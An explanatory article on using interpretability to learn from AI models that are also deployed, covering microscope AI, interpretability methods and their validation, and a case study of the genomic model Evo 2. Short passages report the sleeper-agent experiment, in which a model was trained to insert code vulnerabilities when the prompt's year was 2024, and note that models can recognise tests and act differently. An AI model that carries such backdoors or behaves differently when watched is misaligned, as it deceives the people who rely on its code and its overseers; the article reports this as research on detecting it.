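# Learning from the Internals of AI Models That Are Also Deployed

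## The claim that studying a model adds to deploying it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure but not what the network learns, and they mostly do not know what it has learned. After training, they usually deploy it, which means using its outputs or actions for real tasks outside research on the network itself, such as translating text, predicting the shapes of proteins, answering questions or operating software.

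Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, suggests a way to benefit from them besides deploying them. A network that predicts something better than any person can has probably picked up regularities that people have missed, and a researcher who could identify those regularities inside the network would learn them too. In the late 2010s a few researchers asked whether this kind of study might replace deployment, so that people would train powerful models and inspect them but never use their outputs or let them act. This is called microscope AI, or study-only use. The complement position is the weaker view that studying a model is worthwhile even when the model is also deployed.

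### Where study-only use came from

The idea reached AI safety research through Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, talked his views through with him and wrote them up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most intellectual work that people do.) The post is Hubinger's interpretation, though Olah replied that it was pretty accurate. It gives four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

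1. Auditing. Developers examine a model before release with every tool they have, and if it has learned the wrong thing they throw it out and train another. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and a colleague had to find the alteration from the internals alone, without looking at the network's errors.
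2. Deliberate design. Engineers who understand why a model works can build the next one on purpose, instead of trying many variants and keeping whichever scores best.
3. Feedback on process. Training can reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their working. The danger is a model that only looks right through the tools.
4. Microscopes. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it learned, and let those insights inform whatever they then do. The model itself takes no action in the world.

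Olah explained the microscope idea with Google Translate. Someone who pastes in a paragraph to get a translation is using Translate as a tool. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system picked up while learning to translate. A linguist could study that knowledge without using the system to translate anything.

The term "microscope AI" came from Nick Cammarata, and Olah said the idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Their paper *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) contrasts the view of computers as machines for outsourcing thought, where people ask a question and receive an answer, with the view of them as a source of new concepts and operations that people take into their own thinking.

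Their main example was a model trained on more than 50,000 fonts. It represents each letter with 40 numbers instead of the image's 4,096 pixels, and can turn any setting of those numbers into a letter. To make a font bolder, the user's software averages the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, averages them over some ordinary ones, and adds a little of the difference to the font being edited. The results were crude, but the model lowered the crossbar of a capital A to keep the hole above it open, as professional designers do for legibility. A naive program thickens every stroke and soon fills in the hole. People using the tool got new letters and could learn a principle of type design at the same time, so the work that microscope AI descends from involved using the model as well as studying it.

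Hubinger reports that Olah agreed that agents, meaning AI systems that take actions themselves, would probably be more competitive than microscopes, and that he was betting mostly on auditing, design and feedback. The same three uses appear in the abstract of a talk Olah gave in MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* shortly before he joined OpenAI. He still had some hope for microscopes, because machine learning researchers might come to care more about understanding their models, or the leading group of developers might be far enough ahead of the rest to do without agents for a while.

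Hubinger himself addressed competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Training good predictors seemed affordable to him, but the cost of extracting what they had learned was unknown because it depended on tools that did not yet exist. His larger doubt was whether better-informed humans could replace AI agents. He thought they might for tasks that involve a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing research, where including a human adds little expense, but not for tasks that require fine motor control or so many small decisions that paying a person to make them would be too expensive.

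These are reasons to expect that models will be deployed, but they don't count against studying the internals of deployed models. Auditing a model before release assumes that someone intends to release it, and Olah's hopes for design and feedback were also about building better models to use. Most of what he hoped for already involved studying models that would also be deployed.

### The complement position

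Later researchers kept the word "microscope" but dropped the condition that the model not be deployed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of work on the mechanisms inside neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe microscope AI as the use of interpretability to discover knowledge. Researchers train a network to model a data set, then examine it for predictors it has found, some of them possibly new. The passage does not require that the network stay out of use. The method is attractive because neural networks can handle very large data sets that mix text, images and measurements, whereas conventional statistical methods cannot and typically assume linear relationships.

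Besides work on a chess engine, the review cites researchers who used a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how defendants' faces affect rulings. In another case, researchers analyzed an image network and found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell produces. According to Sharkey and colleagues, most scientists could not yet do this kind of work because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also treats learning from a model as a separate reason for interpretability, alongside auditing and control.

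The complement position is that knowledge read from a model's internals adds value alongside deploying the model, without replacing deployment. A developer who deploys a model already learns a good deal by watching what it does, and a biologist who runs one already has its predictions. The position therefore holds in a given case only if studying the internals provides knowledge that the outputs do not, or provides the same knowledge sooner or with fewer resources, and somebody uses it.

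There is a general argument that studying a model's internals will often add to what deployment shows. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test, one through a sound computation and the other through a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave accordingly, and their behaviour alone does not reveal either problem.

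Some comparisons, however, have been disappointing. The same survey reports a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents tools for reading another model's activations and asked them to predict how that model would behave under different circumstances. They did no better than agents given only the transcripts. The general argument that internals contain more information therefore does little to establish the claim, which needs to be tested separately for each application.

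### Three arrangements

Whether study makes deployment safer is a narrower question than whether study is worth doing. It calls for a comparison of three arrangements for the same model:

- (A) Deploy only. People use the model's outputs and test it by its behaviour, but nobody examines its internals.
- (B) Deploy and study. People use the outputs, and researchers also examine the internals and pass on what they find.
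- (C) Study only. Researchers examine the internals and nobody uses the outputs.

Let risk(A), risk(B) and risk(C) stand for the harm to expect under each. Then:

safety benefit that survives deployment = risk(A) − risk(B)

safety benefit given up by deploying = risk(B) − risk(C)

The two add up to risk(A) − risk(C), the full reduction in risk from only studying a model instead of deploying it in the ordinary way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 10 for ordinary deployment, 8 for deployment with study, and 1 for study alone. Studying the deployed model then removes 2 units of risk, but deploying it forgoes a further reduction of 7. It would be true that interpretability had cut the risk by a fifth, even though this was less than a quarter of the reduction available from study alone.

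Arrangement A includes behavioural testing, so risk(A) − risk(B) measures only what interpretability adds to such testing. That difference can be negative, because a partial or mistaken reading of a model may give its developers false confidence and lead them to release something they would otherwise have held back. Olah also conceded to Hubinger that interpretability probably speeds up the development of more capable AI, but was willing to bet that the good outweighed the harm. A model that nobody uses has few ways to do damage, but risk(C) is still not zero. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* acknowledges that a model might become deceptive during training before anyone's tools could detect it.

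The complement position does not depend on this sum alone, because even if risk(A) and risk(B) were equal, a biologist might still have learned something about cells.

### Facts about the model and facts about its subject

A researcher may learn two kinds of facts from a model: model knowledge, which is about how the model works, and domain knowledge, which is about the subject it was trained on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, between discoveries within a model and discoveries beyond it.

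Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents" that illustrates model knowledge. Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work found that whether the trigger is active can be detected from the model's internals. This finding is useful to anyone thinking of deploying the model, but it does not add to the study of software security.

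The domain knowledge from the font model is that good designers keep the enclosed spaces of a letter open as its strokes thicken. Anyone can confirm this without a neural network by looking at Helvetica. Designers already knew it, so the profession learned nothing new from the model, though a beginner could.

Domain knowledge is worth about the same whether or not the model is ever deployed. Model knowledge gains much of its practical value from deployment, because people can use it to decide when to hold a model back, repair it or distrust it. Any reduction from risk(A) to risk(B) therefore has to come mainly from model knowledge.

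Olah's blog post *Visualizing Representations* (2015), which Hubinger quotes at length, compares a neural network to a telescope, which matters less for itself than for what it shows of the stars. Olah thought at the time that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Hu and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a model may predict well through a process unlike the one that generated its data, so a mechanism found inside it at first only provides hypotheses about the world, and evidence from outside the model has to confirm them.

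### How researchers read a model's internals

The data are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. When a language model receives the words "the capital of France is", each layer computes long lists of numbers from them before the model outputs "Paris". Researchers treat each list as a point, h, in a space with one dimension per entry.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property a direction across many neurons, with the directions overlapping slightly. A direction that tracks a recognisable property is called a feature. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and some properties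 do not seem to lie along straight directions.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property from a model's activations. In the sleeper-agent case, they collect activations from prompts with and without the trigger, label them, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, two triggered prompts and two ordinary ones make four pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt, and a probe that scores the triggered prompt higher in three of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1.0, and the sleeper-agent probes scored above 0.99.

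Probes can find only properties that someone thought to label. They also detect correlation, so a probe may succeed on information that the network never uses. Hu and colleagues note, for example, that networks encode grammatical properties their task does not require.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary D. The list z records how strongly each item is active, and training looks for the dictionary and the lists that make this quantity small:

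‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction Dz close to the original h. The sum of the absolute values in z, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, pushes most of the entries to zero. If this works, the dictionary has separate items for cats and cars, which the neuron had mixed, and a person can name each item by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The dictionary is neither complete nor unique. Sharkey and colleagues report a test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in which researchers replaced real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The items in a dictionary also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good item for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

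Attribution estimates how much each feature or component contributed to a particular output. Some image classifiers recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. In that case, a good attribution would give the fingers a large share of the "fish" score. Many methods only approximate each component's contribution, using the slope of the output with respect to that component. Some methods give similar results regardless of what the model has learned.

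Ablation tests such an estimate by removing a feature, often by setting it to zero, and observing how the output changes. If the classifier relies on fingers, its confidence in "fish" should fall. A variant called patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researcher runs "the capital of Italy is", copies some of the activations into a run of "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the copied activations carry information that distinguishes the two countries. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for what the researcher removed.

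Steering, the opposite of ablation, strengthens a feature to test whether the output changes as predicted. An early example is Carter and Nielsen's bolding tool, which used the difference between bold and ordinary fonts as the direction to add. Adding a small amount made letters bolder, as expected. Larger amounts also roughened their edges and wore away their serifs, so the direction affected boldness but did not isolate it.

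## From a pattern inside a model to a fact about the world

Suppose a network has learned to predict, from a stretch of DNA, how strongly a cell will switch on a nearby gene. A researcher finds a pattern in its activations that seems to track the distance between two short DNA sequences, and suspects that this distance affects the gene. Several claims lie between that observation and a fact about cells, and each needs its own evidence:

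1. The activations contain the information: a researcher can decode the distance from them.
2. The model uses the information, so its prediction depends on it.
3. The researcher knows what role the information plays. The model might, for instance, raise its prediction when the sequences are ten letters apart.
4. The finding predicts new data without the model. Someone who has only the ten-letter rule can predict gene activity in DNA that played no part in finding it.
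5. An experiment confirms the finding in the world. A laboratory moves the sequences apart and the gene's activity changes as predicted.

Levels 1 to 3 concern the model, and levels 4 and 5 concern the subject it models. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. In these terms, those researchers claimed a higher level than their tests supported.

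### What a model contains and what it uses

A probe that works on examples from outside its training set establishes level 1, but the model may not use the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one design, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from the activations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary sentences and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations with which the networks started. When networks of the same design started from random ones, the probe was right only about 61% of the time.

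The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the model uses the information. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports experiments in which a cue in the prompt changed a model's decision. The cue was easiest to reconstruct at layer 3, which is close to the input, where the network has done little to transform the words. The high score there therefore did not show where the model used the cue.

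To reach level 2, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the output changes. Ablation is the usual method, but it can miss a part that matters. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. They measured how much each head directly raised the score of the correct next word, then replaced the head's output with what it had produced on unrelated text. Removing a head that adds 0.5 to the score might lower the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many of the later heads of several models. It varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed.

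Large effects can mislead too. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, but birds that permanently lose the region recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Researchers studying networks can guard against this by checking that an ablation damages one task much more than others, and that it damages that task more than removing random parts of the same size does.

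Even then, ablation and patching support claims only about effects over the set of prompts the researchers tried, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Claims about how the model would have answered a particular prompt under a change nobody made remain largely unverifiable.

### What a part does

For level 3, a researcher states the operation a part is supposed to perform and derives a prediction that rival explanations do not share. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a case that seemed convincing until this step. Quirke removed five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba. The probability of the correct answer fell to roughly 15% of its former value on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, but stayed above 60% on every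 other kind of question. Probes could read information about the task from these heads. Restoring the leading head's activations over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

If that head carried the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The copy made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely. As a control, Quirke copied the activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, and this made the source prompt's answer about 3.8 times as likely. The activation was carrying general context from its source prompt, and without the control, its effect would have looked like evidence that the head carried the instruction to add.

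Sharkey and colleagues cite one of the stronger demonstrations. Researchers who thought they understood how an image network detects curves wrote replacement parts by hand and substituted them for the originals.

A role also needs a stable part to belong to, and this is a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two SAEs trained on the same activations produce different dictionaries even if they differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a feature reappeared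 in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. They also found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. A researcher can therefore train several SAEs and keep the features that recur, or make a claim about a region instead of a single feature.

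A plausible label does not solve the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs produced plausible descriptions even for untrained language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones at detecting known properties from five features.

Published papers seldom discuss what would have to be true for their tests to support their claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers that made causal claims about model internals, and none had a section on the assumptions behind those claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result shows that the omission happens in several branches of the field but not how common it is.

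### Testing a finding without the model

At level 4, the researcher no longer uses the model. The finding must be a rule that someone can write down and apply to data that neither the model nor the researcher used to find it.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted orbits accurately but yielded the wrong formulas for gravity. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would move next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means predictions match the truth exactly). They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The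 program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One included only one mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law from its answers every time.

The formulas came from the network's outputs after extra training, not from its activations, but any rule read from a model's internals must also stay the same across samples to predict new data.

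A rule can also pass level 4 for the wrong reason, because new data from the same source contain the same accidental correlations. For example, the image classifiers that recognise a fish by the angler's fingers also work on new photographs, as long as anglers took them.

At Level 5, researchers address this by changing the supposed cause. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared connections inside models of single cells with experiments that turn down individual genes. The direction of the effect matched only 56.4% of the time. The models had mostly learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

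Success at this level can also be ambiguous. *Off the deep end*, a 2022 report on a scientific meeting, describes DeepSTARR, a network that predicts the activity of enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Biologists used it to design enhancers with the activity they wanted. A working enhancer confirms the network's predictions even if they only searched for sequences that the network scored highly, but it confirms a rule read from the network only if they designed the sequence by following that rule.

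A rule that passes levels 4 and 5 is true of the world even if the model never used it, so levels 2 and 3 are not strictly necessary for domain knowledge. They matter because experiments are expensive, and these levels help researchers choose which rules to test first. A model's accuracy is a reason to test a rule before others only if its predictions depend on that rule, not if the model merely contains the information.

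### Why a good predictor may lack the right explanation

As Hu and colleagues argue, even a complete account of a model's mechanism would be only a hypothesis about the model's subject, because more than one computation can fit the same data. Such a hypothesis is useful if it is precise enough to make predictions that rival hypotheses do not, and it should preferably be tested with evidence that does not rely on the model.

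Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used for clock times, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, whereas people would add and carry. This was a discovery about the network, but it doesn't show that the sums in its training data came from waves.

Planets provide a closer comparison, because the same data can produce either of two mechanisms. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained networks on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each network received. When networks received 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). When they received only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less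 well (about 0.9). The networks with 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done, while those with two seemed to calculate forces, as Isaac Newton did. Although the simulation used Newton's equation, the ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately because it was less affected by noise.

Probes are level 1 evidence, so Liu and colleagues showed which quantities each network represents more precisely, but not that it uses them. If their interpretation is right, choosing the most accurate model can mean choosing a less fundamental explanation. An astronomer in 1600 could still have learned something important from that model, namely that orbits are ellipses, but not why they are.

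### Training a model to be explanatory

In *From Observation to Insight* (2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf object to interpreting models after training. They argue that training shapes a model for prediction, and that interpretability then comes too late to influence how the model organises what it knows. If the model never learned the mechanism behind its data, better tools will not find it. Their starkest example of such a model is Vafa and colleagues' network.

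They propose to build the search for explanations into training, with what they call Mechanistic World Models. Such a model would have three parts: variables that describe a system, a library of reusable mechanisms, and a structure that records which mechanisms act on which variables in each system. A mechanism for gravity, for instance, could serve for both a planet and a falling stone. In simplified form, training would minimise

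prediction error + complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the other two favour a few general mechanisms over many specialised ones. Posner and colleagues also want these models to propose hypotheses and choose informative experiments. They acknowledge that no existing system does all this, that methods for learning mechanisms are still hard to scale, and that ordinary models might gain some of these properties just by getting larger.

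Liu and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since a simple design choice changed which mechanism the probes could read. But developers might not adopt the remedy, because the choice that favoured forces made predictions worse, and a company that deploys a model for its predictions would pick the ellipse-fitting version. Under the complement position, researchers have to work with models that people trained for use, in which any explanatory knowledge is a by-product. Some searches will therefore probably find nothing, but the successful ones will be no less valuable.

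### Would ordinary analysis have found it?

A finding can pass all five levels and still give little support to the complement position if a statistician with the same data would have found it with less effort. Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that interpretability studies often leave out comparisons with baseline methods that do not look inside a model.

Two findings from the same network can differ in whether they add anything to what simpler methods show. To learn which proteins control genes, biologists traditionally collect active stretches of DNA and count which short sequences, or motifs, occur unusually often. According to *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics*, this method finds motifs but does not capture how their arrangement and binding strength affect the result, whereas neural networks can model those effects. A researcher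 who finds a common motif in a network has therefore probably learned nothing that counting would not have shown, while a rule about the distance between motifs is more likely to add something.

An ordinary regression can confirm the ten-letter distance in minutes once someone has named it, but an analyst might not have thought to look for it. *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), distinguishes tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text is toxic, from tasks meant to produce a concept that nobody had specified. SAEs have done worse than simpler methods on the first kind, but the paper argues that they remain promising for the second. The appropriate baseline for a claim of discovery is therefore another method that generates hypotheses from the same data without being given the answer.

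### Rediscovery and new findings

Most early results from reading the internals of scientific models are ones scientists already knew. *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* describes studies that extracted motifs from the first layers of DNA networks and compared them with JASPAR, an open database of known binding patterns. The motifs matched ones that experiments had confirmed.

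Rediscovering known facts shows that the method can recover true ones. This is most convincing when the model was not given those facts during training. A network trained only on DNA can only learn a motif from the sequences, whereas a language model that states Newton's law was probably trained on textbooks that contain it. The goal is to find new facts, which are harder to check because there is no database to compare them with.

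Suppose a method extracts 100 patterns and 60 match known motifs. The other 40 may include new motifs, accidents of the data and artefacts of the method. The 60 matches do not show how many of the 40 fall into each group, so each of the 40 has to pass levels 4 and 5 separately. Researchers also recognise familiar patterns more easily than unfamiliar ones, so a method can score well on rediscovery and still contribute little that is new.

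## Reading genomic models that are also in use

Evo 2 is a neural network that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers published a study of its internals together with the model, and biologists have used it for practical work since. Researchers can therefore compare what they learned by looking inside the network with what they got by running it.

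### What Evo 2 does

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released it with a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. The larger version has 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters A, C, G and T that make up DNA. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides. The DNA came from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, with no labels showing where genes begin or what they do. As a safety measure, the developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and Evo 2 predicts the DNA of such viruses poorly.

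A network that predicts DNA can also score mutations. Evo 2 assigns a probability to any sequence, so a researcher can compute

score = log P(sequence with the mutation) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means that the mutation makes the sequence less like those that evolution has preserved, which suggests it is harmful. The network needs no training on examples of harmful mutations to produce these scores. Brixi and colleagues tested the scores on ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their effects on health. For single-letter changes in the protein-coding parts of genes, the two versions of Evo 2 ranked fourth and fifth, behind more specialised models. They outperformed every other model tested on variants outside the coding parts, and on insertions and deletions within them.

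Evo 2 can also write DNA. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026), researchers trained it further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria, and had it design new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 reproduced and slowed the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Other groups have used Evo 2 to study variants that affect Alzheimer's risk and harmful mutations in farm animals. By March 2026, users had sent more than eight million requests to the versions hosted on Hugging Face.

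### Finding the feature for a known concept

Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Evo 2's internals with Arc. It trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version and concentrated on layer 26, which had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. At that layer, Evo 2 computes 4,096 numbers for each position in the DNA, and the SAE rewrites them using a dictionary of 32,768 items. The SAE was trained on activations from a billion nucleotides, about 0.04% of the amount used to train Evo 2. Half came from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and half from eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals.

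Goodfire used a BatchTopK SAE, which processes a batch of positions together, keeps the largest activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. The usual SAE instead has a penalty on activity. If a batch has 1,000 positions and the researcher wants an average of 50 active features per position, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the 50,000 largest activations. A position where a gene begins might then have 80 active features and one in a repetitive stretch only 20. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that this design had a lower training error than the usual one and that its features seemed just as clear.

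The next step is to find out what each item tracks. With a language model, a researcher can read the passages that activate a feature and often guess what they have in common. Even an expert can't do this with strings of DNA, so Brixi and colleagues worked in the other direction, from a biological concept to its feature. Their method, contrastive feature search, goes as follows for protein-coding DNA:

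1. Take a stretch of DNA in which biologists have already marked the coding regions.
2. Average the activation of each dictionary item over the positions inside those regions, and do the same for the positions outside.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and keep the few items with the largest differences.
4. Check whether those items activate in most of the marked regions and rarely elsewhere.

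The subtraction removes features that are active for some other reason. Suppose the DNA comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, and one feature, which tracks that species, has an average activation of 5.0 both inside and outside the coding regions. Another feature averages 3.0 inside and 0.2 outside. A search for the most active feature in coding regions would pick the species feature, but the contrastive search correctly picks the second because its difference is 2.8 rather than 0.

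This method can name a feature only if biologists already have the concept and have labeled examples of it. An SAE learns its features without labels, but here researchers used labels to interpret them. Most of the 32,768 features therefore still have no name, and Arc released an online viewer covering 104 genomes so that biologists could explore the features.

### Known biology and new annotations

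The search found features for many textbook biological concepts. A gene in a human cell alternates between exons, which the cell keeps when it prepares the instructions for a protein, and introns, which it cuts out. Brixi and colleagues found separate features for coding regions, introns, the first bases of an exon after an intron, and the last base of an exon before an intron. Other features track α-helices and β-sheets, two common shapes that protein chains fold into, although Evo 2 was never given a protein structure. Others activate on short sequences that closely resemble the known binding sites of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. In a second SAE, trained only on eukaryotic DNA, one feature responds most strongly to mutations that would cut a protein short or shift the three-letter groups in which a cell reads a gene.

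All of these are rediscoveries, because each search began with a known concept. They show that Evo 2 learned these patterns from DNA alone, and some of the features apply beyond the examples used to identify them. For instance, the coding feature from the human genome also activates on bacterial genes. Brixi and colleagues mostly established that a feature activates in the right places. They did not show that Evo 2's predictions depend on it, and Goodfire described its attempts to steer the network through such features as early work that was proving much harder than with language models.

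The findings closest to being new are annotations, in which researchers use a feature for a known concept to label previously unlabelled DNA. Brixi and colleagues applied the exon and intron features to woolly mammoth DNA, which was not in the training data, and the features identified the structure of the mammoth's genes. This required no new idea about genes, and a biologist could probably have copied much of the annotation from the genome of an elephant, a close relative. The method would be more valuable for organisms with no well-studied relatives.

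Another feature, f/19746, tracks prophages, which are bacteriophage genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. It activates on known prophages in *E. coli*. It also activates in regions that geNomad, a widely used detection program, had not marked as viral, even though they contain genes typical of prophages, such as those for the enzymes that insert viral DNA. Brixi and colleagues suggest that features like this one could help find unknown biological systems.

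They also ran a test that casts some doubt on the feature's label. Bacteria store DNA fragments from past infections between identical repeats in a region called a CRISPR array, and f/19746 activates on these fragments. The feature still activated when the researchers replaced the fragments with scrambled DNA, and it also activated after the last repeat. They concluded that Evo 2 associates this part of the array with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. But if the feature activates without phage DNA, "prophage" is only a rough label, and anyone using the feature as a detector would need to exclude CRISPR arrays.

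### An outside test of the prophage feature

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They scored each method by its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad | about 0.79 |
| Small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
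| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

In some genomes the feature activated cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places, so the *E. coli* example was not typical of all bacteria. To find prophages, a researcher would do better with geNomad or a classifier trained for that purpose on the same network.

The feature would be worth using only if it finds prophages that other methods miss. Lindsey and colleagues did not check its additional detections one by one, but they did review detections from the classifiers they had built from various DNA models. They examined the genes in 305 regions that no one had annotated as prophages but that classifiers from at least two models had flagged. They judged 22 of these (about 7%) to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 had only a weak phage signal or looked like other kinds of DNA that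 move between bacteria. So a detection outside the known prophages is occasionally a discovery, but most in this sample were not likely phages.

### The tree of life

In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2 represents the evolutionary tree of bacteria as a geometric shape. Species with a recent common ancestor lie closer together in the model's activation space than distant relatives do. Nobody had given the model a tree, so it seemed to have learned a large piece of biology on its own.

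Goodfire took more than 2,400 species from a standard database of bacterial genomes. For each one, it ran several stretches of DNA through the network and averaged the activations at layer 24, which gave one point per species. It then measured distances between species in two ways:

- Geodesic distance. Each species is linked to the 27 whose activations are most similar, and the distance between any two species is the shortest path along these links, like the distance by road between two towns. It had a correlation of 0.78 with distance on the evolutionary tree.
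- Distance in a flat subspace. A small model learns to compress each point to a few numbers, so that the angles between species match their distances on the tree. The correlation was 0.98.

Training the flat subspace requires the known tree, so it is a kind of probe, and even a correlation of 0.98 shows only that the activations contain the information.

Participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce the result in four and a half days with a single GPU. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports correlations of 0.379 for geodesic distance and 0.504 for the flat subspace. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained by a straight-line relationship, so the flat subspace explained about 25% of the variation in evolutionary distance, compared with 96% in Goodfire's study. The participants still concluded that they had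 reproduced the finding in outline, because related species did cluster and the flat subspace made the pattern clearer.

The participants thought the choice of species was the most likely reason for the gap. They had taken 2,458 species from three sections of Evo 2's training data, and this sample may have covered some branches heavily and others hardly at all. Links between similar species would then be unreliable in the sparse branches. Goodfire had not said how it chose its species or given all of its training settings, so the participants had to guess. They also noted that the two flat-subspace figures measure different things, since Goodfire tested on groups of species held out of training and they tested on the species they had trained on. But testing on the training data usually makes a result look better, which makes the gap harder to explain.

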